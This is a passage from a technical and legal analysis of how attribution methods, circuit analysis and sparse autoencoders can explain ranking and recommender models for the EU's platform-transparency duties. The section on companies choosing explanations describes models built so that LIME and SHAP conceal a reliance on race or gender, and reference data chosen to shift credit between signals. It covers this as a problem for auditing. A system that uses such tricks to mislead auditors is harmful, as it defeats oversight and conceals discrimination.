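In the toy ranker, the post scores 0.50 for a viewer who follows the author and has replied before. If an unknown signal counts as "no", the starting value is 0.10. If the follow is added first, it raises the score by 0.10, and the reply then adds 0.30. If the reply is added first, the score doesn't change, and the follow then adds 0.40. Averaged over the two orders, the follow gets 0.25 and the reply 0.15.

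The analyst could instead use the average score of all viewers who share the known signals. When no signals are known, this is the average for all 1,000 viewers, which is 0.142. The average is 0.30 among the 210 who follow the author and 0.45 among the 80 who have replied. The follow now adds 0.158 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, an average of 0.104. The reply adds 0.308 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, an average of 0.254.

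| What replaces an unknown signal | Starting value | Follows the author | Has replied before |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| The average among viewers who share the known signals | 0.142 | 0.104 | 0.254 |
| Values from all 1,000 viewers, whatever the known signals are | 0.142 | 0.199 | 0.159 |

The order reverses between the first two rows, although the ranker, the viewer and the post are the same. The third row has the same starting value as the second but puts the follow first again, so the new starting value did not cause the reversal. In the second row, knowing that someone has replied raises the expected score mainly because 70 of the 80 people who have replied also follow the author, so the reply gets credit for the effect of the follow.

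Statisticians call the second row's approach observational and the third row's interventional. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the criteria that are most significant in determining what users see. This wording favours the interventional approach, which measures what the ranker does with a signal. The observational approach can give a large share to a signal the model ignores, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. But the interventional approach relies on combinations of signals that rarely occur. In the toy ranker, it treats about 63 viewers in 1,000 as having replied without following the author, when the real number is 10. A trained model may respond oddly to combinations that were very rare in its training data.

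The law does not prescribe either approach, so a platform's statement about relative importance again depends on a technical choice.

### Integrated gradients and local surrogates

Integrated gradients divides a neural network's output among its input signals. The analyst picks a baseline input, moves in a straight line from there to the real input, and measures at each point how strongly the output responds to each signal. A signal's share is its total change along that line multiplied by the output's average response to it. In the toy ranker, a path from "neither" to "both" again gives the follow 0.25 and the reply 0.15, although the points in between represent viewers who half follow an author.

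A local surrogate is a simple formula that approximates the model near one input. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how LIME builds one. LIME creates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each and fits a weighted sum to the results, with closer copies counting more. The weights in that sum are the attributions. If all four possible viewers count equally, the toy ranker's attributions are 0.25 and 0.15. They rise towards 0.40 and 0.30 as the analyst gives more weight to viewers similar to the one in question. LIME's attributions do not have to add up to the score.

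### Why a ranking is harder to attribute than a score

These methods divide a single number, but users see an ordered list, so an analyst who wants to explain the order first has to turn it into a number. That number could be one post's position, whether one post ranks above another, how many of the top ten posts stay in the top ten, or how similar the whole list remains.

On the quiet evening from the credit-score comparison, our post would come second with both signals, third with the follow alone, and fourth with the reply alone or neither signal. The Shapley value for its position gives the follow 1.5 places and the reply 0.5. On the busy evening, the post would come second with both signals and fourth otherwise, so each signal gets one place. By this measure, the follow is three times as important as the reply on the quiet evening and equally important on the busy one, only because the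 rival posts have different scores.

A signal can also contribute heavily to every item's score without affecting the order. In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) built a small hiring model in which candidates who lack the minimum requirements usually drop to the bottom. When every candidate met the requirements, the requirements signal could not have changed anyone's place, but ordinary SHAP still gave it a high value because the method explained each candidate's score separately.

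### Attribution methods for rankings

RankingSHAP avoids this mistake by hiding the same signals for every item, reranking the items and comparing the new order with the original. The comparison usually uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of items is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The method then calculates Shapley values for that number. In the hiring example, it gave the requirements a value close to zero. It was also the only one of the three methods tested that gave the candidate's university more weight when the model penalised someone for it.

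Heuss and colleagues also tested RankingSHAP on two public search datasets, with 46 and 136 signals per item. For the three most important signals, its ranks were off by an average of 0.1 places on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second. Ordinary SHAP, averaged over the top five results, was off by 2.7 and 24.1. The "ground truth" was itself a Shapley value for the whole list, estimated from a much larger sample. The test therefore shows that RankingSHAP estimates its own definition of importance well and that explaining items one by one is a poor substitute, but not that the definition is right.

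In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) divide a measure of list quality, which is higher when relevant items are near the top, among the input features. They test the attributions by rebuilding the ranking from them and comparing the result with the model's order. For a ranker based on the language model BERT, Kendall's tau was 0.59 for lists of 10 documents, 0.45 for 20 and 0.39 for 100. If there are no ties, about 80% of pairs were in the right order in the lists of 10 and 70% in the lists of 100, and guessing would get 50%. RankingSHAP scored 0.45, 0.38 and 0.28 on the same lists. In a study with 30 people, participants who saw RankSHAP's attributions reordered five passages with a tau of 0.56, compared with 0.52 for RankingSHAP and 0.23 for random attributions.

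Chowdhury and colleagues argue that RankingSHAP violates the Shapley conditions, while Heuss and colleagues argue that it inherits them. Heuss and colleagues seem to be right about their own method, since exact Shapley values meet the conditions for whatever number they divide. The real difference between the teams is which number to divide. For a legal notice, a measure of what changes on the screen seems more suitable than a measure of how good the list is.

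Later work covers more of the system. Standke and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the scoring weights in a ranking formula, which would suit a weighted sum like Instagram's. Calculating them exactly can be intractable, for instance when explaining whether an item makes the top of the list, but sampling gives a good estimate. The analyst must also decide which alternative weights the platform might have chosen. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) adapts RankSHAP's framework to explain how far one answer moves up or down, and can calculate the values exactly because it has few parts to consider.

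*FairFRESH* (2026) comes closer to the legal sense of "parameter". It attributes a food recommender's results for 500 households to components such as taste and what is in the pantry. The pantry accounted for 40% of the total, about twice as much as taste. The attribution scores, which are Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.763 with the loss from removing each component. The Banzhaf index, an alternative that weights the sets of components differently, had a correlation of only 0.597 but also ranked the pantry first. *FairFRESH* cautions that this removal test and the attribution remove components in the same way, so they partly agree by design.

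Results can be worse on other recommenders. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) compares methods on matrix factorisation, an older type of recommendation model. On one test, where lower is better, SHAP scored 0.879, worse than a plain similarity measure at 0.789, while a SHAP variant for neural networks scored 0.745. Because SHAP variants can score differently, a platform that reports only that it "used SHAP" tells an auditor very little.

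### How often do the methods disagree?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen attribution methods contradict each other about the same prediction. They also compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that used just seven signals to predict whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the signals in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on text, which has many more signals. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both treated patches of the picture as the signals. In a follow-up study with practitioners, 86% of responses showed that people either chose between methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite, or didn't know how to choose.

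One reply is that many of these conflicts are not real contradictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods can disagree meaningfully only if they explain the same output, treat missing signals alike and use the same baseline. It recommends checking these points and then measuring each method's sampling error before reporting a conflict. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise traces disagreement to how methods hide signals and handle combinations of them, and shows that correlation between signals alone can cause it. The toy ranker's reversal is one such case, since each answer is correct for the question it addresses.

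This reply explains the conflicts but does not help a platform choose a question. Agreement between methods does not prove that an explanation is right either, because *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that methods can agree and all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more about them. A platform that did this would have more consistent explanations to show an auditor, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

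More recent work shows that the same method can also give different answers for models that behave alike. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, at least one of the three most important signals differed, and in 8.0% the models shared none of the three. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when signals are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete. If two signals are interchangeable, their order flips in close to half of the retrained models, and using a different version of SHAP does not prevent this.

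If a platform retrains often, the order of two correlated criteria could therefore change with no noticeable change in the feed. Marketplaces would have the most trouble, because they have to notify sellers before such a change. But a notice does not have to be complete in the theorem's sense, so it could present two closely related criteria as a pair without ranking them.

### Attributions and the effect of a change

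Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, some common attribution methods cannot reliably predict how the output responds to a small change in a signal, and in the worst case do no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and which treat each signal separately if the model does.

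This is because these methods mix the model's behaviour near the real input with its behaviour far from it. Suppose a model scores one-minute videos higher than ten-minute ones, but among short videos gives higher scores to those that are slightly longer. The attribution for a one-minute video's length could be positive because the video scores higher than the ten-minute videos in the baseline. The video's maker might then conclude that cutting it further would raise its score, when doing so would lower it.

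The theorem applies only to signals that can take many values, so it does not cover the toy ranker, but the toy ranker has a similar problem. A second ranker could add 0.25 for following and 0.15 for an earlier reply, with no bonus for the combination. If unknown signals count as "no", this ranker gets the same attributions as the original for a viewer with both signals. But for a viewer who has only replied, its score is 0.25 instead of 0.10.

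A worst-case result may not apply to the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to guess whether raising a signal would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the signal at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

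*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) evaluates explanations by whether they narrow down which model could have produced them, and reaches a similar conclusion. For complex models, many popular methods fail this test unless the analyst can assume more about the model or modifies the method. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which exact SHAP scores are misleading about which signals matter.

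Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the signal directly by changing it many times and recording the output. For a model with ten signals whose output cannot jump, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the signals moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That is a modest number of runs for a company that scores hundreds of posts per request.

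The limit affects some legal duties more than others. Attribution can help identify which signals account for most of a score, because it divides the score among them. It is a poor basis for telling users whether a criterion makes a post more or less likely to appear, sellers what to improve, or someone like CK how different data would have changed the result.

### When the company chooses the explanation

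A company under investigation has an interest in what the attributions show. Slack and colleagues built models whose decisions depended only on race or gender but whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such models. An auditor who can read the code may also be able to spot such a model, because someone has to build it on purpose.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company can influence attribution scores without cheating. It can choose the attribution method, its settings, the model and the reference data used as the baseline, and defend each choice as reasonable. In one example, changing the reference data from everyone to a single group moves almost all the credit from one signal to another.

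The toy ranker gives the same result. If the company draws its reference data only from the 210 viewers who follow the author, the follow gets 0 and the reply gets 0.20. If it uses the 80 viewers who have replied, the reply gets 0 and the follow gets 0.05. The company could give a plausible reason for either group, and a judge who saw only the final chart would not know the company had a choice.

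This argument is convincing for the explanations companies give about themselves, which outsiders cannot easily check. Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied auditors who can request decisions and explanations but cannot see inside the model. They may need a very large number of requests to detect inconsistent explanations, especially if the model uses many signals. Users who pooled the reasons a platform gave them would have the same problem.

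If an auditor chooses the method and runs it on the company's systems, as the DSA's audit rules allow, the company no longer controls the method, settings or reference data. It still chooses the model, and that choice can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues found that two models that agreed on 94% of predictions had different SHAP explanations even where they agreed. This matters less for an Article 27 notice, because the notice has to describe the model the company actually uses.

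Bordt and colleagues would reply that an auditor with this much access should ignore explanations and test the system directly. That works well for checking whether the system discriminates. But to check which criteria are "most significant", an auditor has to combine the results of many tests into an order of importance, and Shapley values are one way to do that. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and care mainly about who designs the tests. They also wrote about explanations of single decisions, whereas Article 27 calls for a general account.

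Auditors do not have to trust any single attribution method. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) tests a language model's explanations of repeat purchases by hiding the signals they cite and checking whether those signals help rank the products. An auditor could similarly hide the criteria listed in a platform's notice. If the feed barely changed, the notice would be hard to defend.

If the auditor accepted a company benchmark with the method and reference group already fixed, the company would still have the influence that worries Bordt and colleagues.

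### Averages over many users

A notice describes the system in general, so a platform would have to combine attributions for many people. Shapley values allow this because they are additive, as *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains for search queries. But in the toy ranker, each signal's positive and negative shares cancel out if the starting value is the population's average score. The analyst has to average the absolute values instead, which discards the direction of each effect.

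| What replaces an unknown signal | Average size, follows the author | Average size, has replied before | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.0315 | 0.0105 | 3.0 |
| Values from all 1,000 viewers | 0.0504 | 0.0227 | 2.2 |
| The average among viewers who share the known signals | 0.0485 | 0.0386 | 1.3 |

Following the author now comes first in every row, even the one where the reply came first for a viewer with both signals. A platform with this ranker could fairly write that, across all its users, following counts for more than an earlier reply, but not that it counts three times as much, because the ratio depends on the row. The claim holds only for users as a whole. When each signal was scored only among viewers who have it, removing the signal put the reply first, while Shapley values with "no" for unknown signals put the follow slightly ahead (0.15 against 0.13).

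Attribution scores can support a list of the most significant criteria if the same criteria rank highest under several reasonable methods and reference groups. They can also support a rough order where the gaps between scores are large, as long as the platform states which people the analysis covered and repeats it when the model is retrained. A signal with a negligible share under all the methods probably doesn't belong on the list, but the platform should confirm this by changing the signal directly, because a signal with a small score can still have a real effect.

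The duty to give reasons for relative importance is harder to meet with attribution scores. Attributions of 0.25 and 0.15 do not show that a reply counts only for followers, and an average over 1,000 viewers shows even less. Some methods also score pairs of signals, which would help in a case this small, but the 280 events that Airbnb's transformer can take as input form about 39,000 pairs. Attribution could show that a dozen old bookings raised a home's score, but an analyst would still have to find out whether the model had used their price, their location or how far ahead the guest had booked.

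## What can circuits and learned features show about a ranking model?

Researchers have to examine a ranking model's internal state to find out what information it extracts from a guest's past bookings. This state is the set of numbers the model computes between input and output. It differs for each guest and item, while the learned weights stay the same until the next training run. Researchers can record the state, change part of it while the model runs, and see how this affects the score.

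### Copying a state from one run into another

The basic technique is called activation patching. Suppose a platform has trained a neural network that gives the same four scores as the toy ranker, and an analyst wants to know which part of it responds to an earlier reply. The analyst picks two viewers who both follow the author, only one of whom has replied before, and runs the model three times:

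1. In the run for the viewer who only follows, the analyst saves the internal state. The score is 0.20.
2. In the run for the viewer who has also replied, the score is 0.50.
3. The analyst repeats the second run but replaces the value of one internal unit with the value saved from the first.

If the score falls to 0.20, the reply's whole effect on the score passes through that unit. If it stays at 0.50, the effect passes through other parts of the model, and the analyst tries the next unit.

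In the simplest such network, one unit is active only when both signals are present. Switching it off lowers the score of a viewer with both signals from 0.50 to 0.20 and leaves everyone else's score unchanged. But the network could also start every follower at 0.50 and contain a unit that takes 0.30 away from those who have never replied. The two versions respond differently to the analyst's tests:

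| Test | Network with a bonus unit | Network with a penalty unit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the unit's state from the viewer who only follows to the viewer with both signals | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Switch the unit off for the viewer with both signals | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Switch the unit off for the viewer who only follows | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.50 |

Copying the state has the same effect in both networks, so it shows which unit handles the reply but not how. Switching the unit off shows how the networks differ. An engineer would need to know this difference to change the rule, but users would not, because each viewer gets the same score from either network.

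In both networks, an earlier reply counts only if the user also follows the author. A notice that listed "following the author" and "earlier replies" as separate criteria would omit this. Behavioural tests would also reveal it in a ranker this small, but in a large model, an analyst who finds a unit that responds to a particular combination knows which one to test.

The result also depends on which viewers the analyst compares. If neither viewer follows the author, the reply does not affect the score, so patching would show no effect. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to language models that read code, warns that results vary with the pair of inputs, the size of the part copied and how the output is measured. It treats patching as evidence that a part contributes to the output under a particular set-up, not as a complete explanation of the model.

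### Tracing a circuit

Once analysts have found an important unit, they can use path patching to find out what activates it. This method changes what one part of the model sends to another while holding everything else constant.

In the network with the bonus unit, following the author adds 0.10 to the score directly and also helps activate the bonus unit, which adds 0.30. For a viewer with both signals, removing the follow from the direct route alone lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.40, removing it only from the bonus unit's input lowers the score to 0.20, and removing it from both lowers the score to 0.10. By working backwards from the score in this way, the analyst can draw the circuit, the connected parts that carry out this step of the ranking.

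Real models have far more routes to check. *APP* (2025), a paper on speeding up the search, notes that finding circuits still takes a lot of computation. Some tools automate the search by patching one component after another and discarding those whose effect falls below a threshold. A high threshold makes the circuit easier to read but leaves out weaker effects.

### How two search rankers match words

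Search rankers are a good place to try these methods because researchers already have clear ideas about what makes a document relevant. One is that a document should score higher the more often it contains a query word.

In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, Van Marken and Petcu (2025) looked for this rule in TAS-B, a transformer that turns queries and documents into embeddings. TAS-B has 72 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the others. The researchers added a query word to the end of a document and the filler word "a" to the end of a copy, so that both had the same length. They copied the state of one head at a time from the model's run on the first document into its run on the second, and measured how much of the difference in score this restored.

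Three attention heads accounted for most of the extra word's effect on the score in the highest-ranked documents, but had little effect in the lowest-ranked ones. When the extra word came at the beginning instead of the end, the same heads affected the score in the opposite direction. The test also used only the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, for which the extra word mattered most. The heads clearly help to count words, but they may matter less in ordinary searches.

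Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, came closer to explaining a whole ranking model. They studied a publicly available cross-encoder, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, which reads a query and a document together and returns one score. They wanted to know whether it had learned something like BM25, a formula that search engineers have long relied on:

score = Σ IDF(t) × TF(t) × (k₁ + 1) / [TF(t) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length)]

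The sum runs over the words t in the query. TF(t) is the number of times the word appears in the document, and IDF(t) is higher for words that few documents contain. k₁ controls how quickly the benefit of repeating a word levels off, and b controls how much the formula penalises long documents. If k₁ is 1.2 and the document is of average length, a word counts 1.0 times its IDF if it appears once, 1.38 times if it appears twice and 1.96 times if it appears ten times, and the multiplier always stays below 2.2.

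Lu and colleagues started from 10,000 pairs of web searches and documents and made small changes to the documents. For a search about Quebec, they might add the word "Quebec" to the end of a document, or a related word such as "Toronto". They then used path patching to trace how the change reached the score, and found three groups of attention heads:

- Thirteen heads in the early and middle layers match the words of the query with those of the document. They respond most strongly to identical words and more weakly to words with similar meanings.
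- Two heads further on spread the matches for rare query words across the rest of the query.
- Four heads in a late layer collect the matches for the final score, with different heads concentrating on rarer or more common words.

The researchers tested this account by replacing the output of the 13 matching heads with its average. The mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4 on the model's own scale. For documents with an added related word, the mean score fell from −2.0 to −4.6.

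The researchers also found where the model stores the rarity of words. Its embedding table contains one number per word that correlates with IDF at −0.71. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), describes how they edited this number. Making "computer" look rarer raised the score of a document that read "computer computer computer", and making it look more common lowered it. The trend held across most of the range they tried but reversed slightly in places.

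In the same version, Lu and colleagues condensed their account into a simple formula and compared it with the model on 12 search datasets. The median correlation with the model's scores was 0.84, against 0.46 for ordinary BM25. The formula therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation in the scores. It was less successful at putting documents in order. On documents that BM25 had retrieved, its median ranking accuracy was 0.43, while both the model and BM25 itself reached 0.50. (The measure is NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant items near the top.)

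The researchers suggest that the missing part may lie in layers they did not analyse, in effects that a weighted sum cannot capture, or in general knowledge the model learned in training. The two versions of the paper also report opposite results from one test. When the researchers padded documents with irrelevant sentences, the matching heads gave them more attention according to the earlier version and less according to the later one.

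This is still the most complete account among these studies of how a neural ranker works. It supports the claim that the model matches words by meaning and gives rare words more weight, but nobody could use it to explain why one document ranked third and another fourth.

### Splitting a state into learned features

Recommenders are harder to study in this way because researchers have no equivalent of BM25 to look for. Individual units are also hard to label, since one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's state as a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once.

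Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, trained one on a small transformer that predicts the next film a person will watch. An encoder turns the model's state x into a list of features, setting all negative values to zero. A decoder then uses the features to produce x̂, its best reconstruction of x. Training minimises this quantity:

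loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features' activations)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty equal to λ times the total feature activations. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction with an error of 0.04 and total activations of 2.0 has a loss of 0.24. A rougher one, with an error of 0.10 and total activations of 1.0, has a loss of 0.20, so training moves toward the rougher one. A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

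To see what this did to the recommendations, Klenitskiy and colleagues replaced the model's state with the reconstruction and let the model continue from there:

| λ | Active features, on average | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.041 |

With λ at 0.1, the chosen value, about 102 of the 2,048 features are active at each step, although the original state consists of only 64 numbers. No user could take in 102 reasons for a recommendation. With λ at 0.3, only nine features are active, but the model loses 13% of its accuracy, so those features describe a noticeably worse recommender than the real one.

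Other designs make this trade-off less severe. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) kept only a fixed number of the most active features. They studied collaborative filtering, which recommends items from patterns in what many people have chosen, and trained 288 sparse autoencoders on public film and music data. On one film model, eight active features preserved 87% of the original accuracy, and 32 preserved 94%. The figure for 32 rose to 97% when training compared the direction of the original and reconstructed embeddings instead of the distance between them, but the same change made recommendations much worse on a second type of model. Two of the five authors, including Spišák, work for Recombee, which sells recommendation software.

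*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) adds another term to the training objective, which penalises the autoencoder if its reconstructed embeddings change the recommender's predicted scores. This is sensible for a legal disclosure, because a platform has to explain the order of the items, and an accurate reconstruction is useful only if it preserves that order.

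### How the features get their names

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means. Klenitskiy and colleagues did this using existing genre labels. They ran the model on MovieLens-20M, a public collection of film ratings, and found the feature that correlated best with each genre. The correlation was 0.71 for horror and 0.64 for science fiction but only 0.29 for crime, with an average of 0.44. The best single units in the original layer averaged 0.20, so the features were easier to name than the units. Results were similar on the music dataset Music4All.

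A feature named after a broad genre may cover only part of it. The feature that best matched action films was active for only 44% of them. Other features matched none of the labels in the dataset. One responded to Japanese animation, one to Star Wars films, one to films in languages other than English and one to films from the 1980s. The model had received no titles, genres or dates and had learned these groupings only from which films people watched and in what order.

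Spišák and colleagues named features with tags that users had added to films. The tags that matched specific features most closely were often names of people or characters, such as Quentin Tarantino and James Bond, while "boring" was among the least specific tags.

Arviv and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.5 label each feature based on the items that activated it most. They used the film dataset MovieLens 1M and the music dataset Last.FM, and checked the labels against the items' genres. In one film model, all of the top 50 films for the "horror" feature were horror films, but only 52% of those for "crime" were crime films. They also found features for popularity. In their neural film model, the ten films that most activated the popularity feature ranked on average in the top 1% by popularity.

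Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for features that respond to popularity. They created artificial users who had chosen only popular items or only obscure ones, and compared how strongly each feature responded to the two groups. In a larger study, *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) gave each artificial user 50 items from either the most popular 10% or the least popular 10%. They then checked the results on real users in film, beer and restaurant data, and found that those who most activated the strongest popularity feature had unusually mainstream histories.

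Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, used a language model to label 50 features from a recommender trained on Amazon Fashion, a public dataset with about 1.1 million users and 182,000 products. Six features responded mainly to women's clothing, underwear and shoes. Alfasi and colleagues call these a gender axis, but also conclude that the features represent preferences for certain products rather than gender as such. The second description is safer because they examined what the products had in common and did not compare the features with the buyers' gender.

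### Turning features up and down

A feature may have a convincing name and still have no effect on the recommendations. Researchers test this by steering, which means setting a feature to a higher or lower value, rebuilding the model's state from the altered features and letting the model produce its list. The studies measured different things, so the results are only roughly comparable:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Effect on recommendations | Cost |
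|---|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | A feature for one genre | The genre's share of the top ten rose or fell with the feature | Usually under 10% of accuracy for settings between −2 and 2, and possibly much more beyond 5 in either direction |
| Spišák and colleagues | A feature for one tag | More items with that tag on one model, but one method failed completely on the other | Recommendations stayed relevant under mild steering on the first model |
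| Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025 | Features for popular and obscure items | Inequality between items fell from 0.75 to 0.67 for films and from 0.59 to 0.48 for music | 5% of accuracy for films, 3% for music |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Six features for women's products | Women's products rose from 53% to 54% of the list, or fell to 52% | Lists kept about 97% of their items |

(The measure of inequality is the Gini index, which is zero if the system recommends every item equally often.)

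The results for genre features are the clearest. For one user whose list consisted mostly of action films and thrillers, setting the science-fiction feature to 5 filled the list with science fiction. Action films and thrillers remained common among the new recommendations, so the user's other interests still affected the results. But the feature almost never reaches 5 in real data, and a large effect at that value does not show that the feature matters much at its normal level.

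Switching a feature off can also have less effect than its name suggests. Another user's list was all science fiction, and setting the feature to zero removed only some of those films. To remove them all, the researchers had to set it to −2, a value it never takes on its own. The model must have been using other parts of its state to represent the same taste.

A good way to check whether features have a specific effect is to steer random features by the same amount and compare the results. Ahmadov and Mansoury did this in their 2026 study, measuring the share of items that appeared in at least five people's recommendations. On the film data, steering the popularity features raised the share to 57%, compared with 48% for random features. On the restaurant data, the shares were 36% and 34%, and random features did slightly better under one setting. The popularity features therefore have a specific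 effect on films, but the evidence for restaurants is weak.

Alfasi and colleagues report no such check, and the effect they found is small. A change of one percentage point in a list of 50 products is half a product per person, averaged over only 50 people. Larger changes to the features produced larger shifts, which suggests that the features influence what the system recommends, but the results do not show that they have much influence on anyone's list.

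### From film ratings to a live feed

All of these recommender studies used public datasets, even the one that two Recombee employees co-wrote, which used film and music data. No platform seems to have published a mechanistic analysis of the model that ranks its own feed or search results. The closest examples are Google's work on DeepRank and Pinterest's edits to learned weights, but neither company published a list of what its ranker had learned.

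The models in these studies are also tiny by commercial standards. Klenitskiy and colleagues' transformer has three layers and a state of 64 numbers, and the film models of Arviv and colleagues use 20 numbers per film. Pinterest's ranker has 1.37 billion learned weights. Size alone may not rule out this kind of analysis, since researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on large language models. Spišák and colleagues used 32 million and 114 million user embeddings in their own training runs, which they compare with a language model run that used a billion states. A big platform could afford a run that large and has far more data than any of these researchers.

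The kind of content may be a bigger problem. A researcher can check a feature's name against established genres for films, but most social media posts have no such labels. Much of what matters in a feed, such as how close two people are or how recent a post is, also does not describe the content. A platform would have to create its own labels, perhaps with language models.

Feed models also predict several reactions at once. Suppose a learned feature lowers the predicted chance of a like by 0.05 and raises that of a reply by 0.01. The feature raises the post's score by 0.05 if a reply counts as much as ten likes, but lowers it by 0.03 if a reply counts as much as two. An analyst who studied only the model would not know how replies are weighted against likes, and so could not tell users whether the feature helps or harms a post.

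### What a platform could add to its description

The work on search comes closest to producing text that a company could publish. Based on the BM25 findings, a search engine that used such a model could write: "A page ranks higher if it contains your search words or words with similar meanings. Rare words count for more, and repeating a word helps less each time." These sentences name criteria, describe how they affect ranking and give some information about their relative importance, as the P2B rules require of search engines. The company might still want to withhold the finding that adding a query word to the end of a page can raise its score, because spammers could use it to manipulate results.

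A platform could also use learned features to make a broad label more specific. A film service that now lists "what you have watched" could add that its model has learned to group films by decade and language as well as genre. Nobody designed those groups, so they would not appear in the service's design documents. Knowing about a popularity feature would be especially useful to smaller sellers and creators, because a company might truthfully state that it does not feed sales figures into its ranker even though the model has learned from purchases which products are popular.

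The description should also include combinations, at least where they change what users should expect. The P2B rules let a search engine name a combination as one parameter. A platform using the toy ranker could do the same under Article 27 of the DSA, with a criterion such as "people you follow and have replied to". The recommender studies are of little help here so far, because they mostly name features one at a time and don't trace how the model combines them.

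Sensitive traits are the most serious case, and the items alone don't provide enough evidence to identify them. To show that a fashion recommender infers gender, or that a video feed infers depression, an analyst would have to compare the model's features with information about the users themselves. A platform may not have that information, or be allowed to collect it. If it does have it, a linear probe may be enough. This is a simpler tool, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a known trait in a model's state. In Klenitskiy and colleagues' tests, probes had an average correlation of 0.70 with film genres, much higher than sparse features had, and steered the recommendations about as well. The analyst would still have to change the trait's representation in the model and check whether the recommendations change, because a model can contain information that it does not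 use. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the analyst does not know which traits to look for.

None of these methods by itself produces a list of the most significant criteria. A platform could switch off each learned feature in turn and measure how much the feed changes, but, as with attribution scores, it would have to decide which users to count and what to put in the feature's place. It would also have to deal with the many features that nobody can name.

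A platform should be even more careful about using these methods to show that its model ignores something. In the Music4All data, no sparse feature matched pop music well, but a single unit in the original model matched it much better. The autoencoder had split pop into narrower categories. An auditor who searched only the sparse features might have concluded that the model did not recognise the most popular genre in the dataset.

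## Would two analysts find the same mechanism?

A finding about a ranking model is weak evidence if a second examiner with the same access would reach a different one. Opposing experts in court will try to repeat each other's work, and next year's auditor may want to check this year's result. Two analysts could disagree even if neither makes a mistake. Several explanations may fit the same network, the analysts' tools may give different results on each run, or the company may have retrained the model between the two analyses.

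### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", a rule that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations using the two usual approaches in interpretability research.

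They first worked from the network, running each possible circuit on its own, and found 85 that computed the rule perfectly. They then matched the units in each circuit to logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1", and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. They also worked from an algorithm, searching for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another about what the network computes or where.

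As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Networks that learned several rules at once allowed fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four rules. A feed model that predicts a dozen reactions may therefore allow somewhat fewer explanations than one that predicts a single reaction, but nobody could list all its circuits to check.

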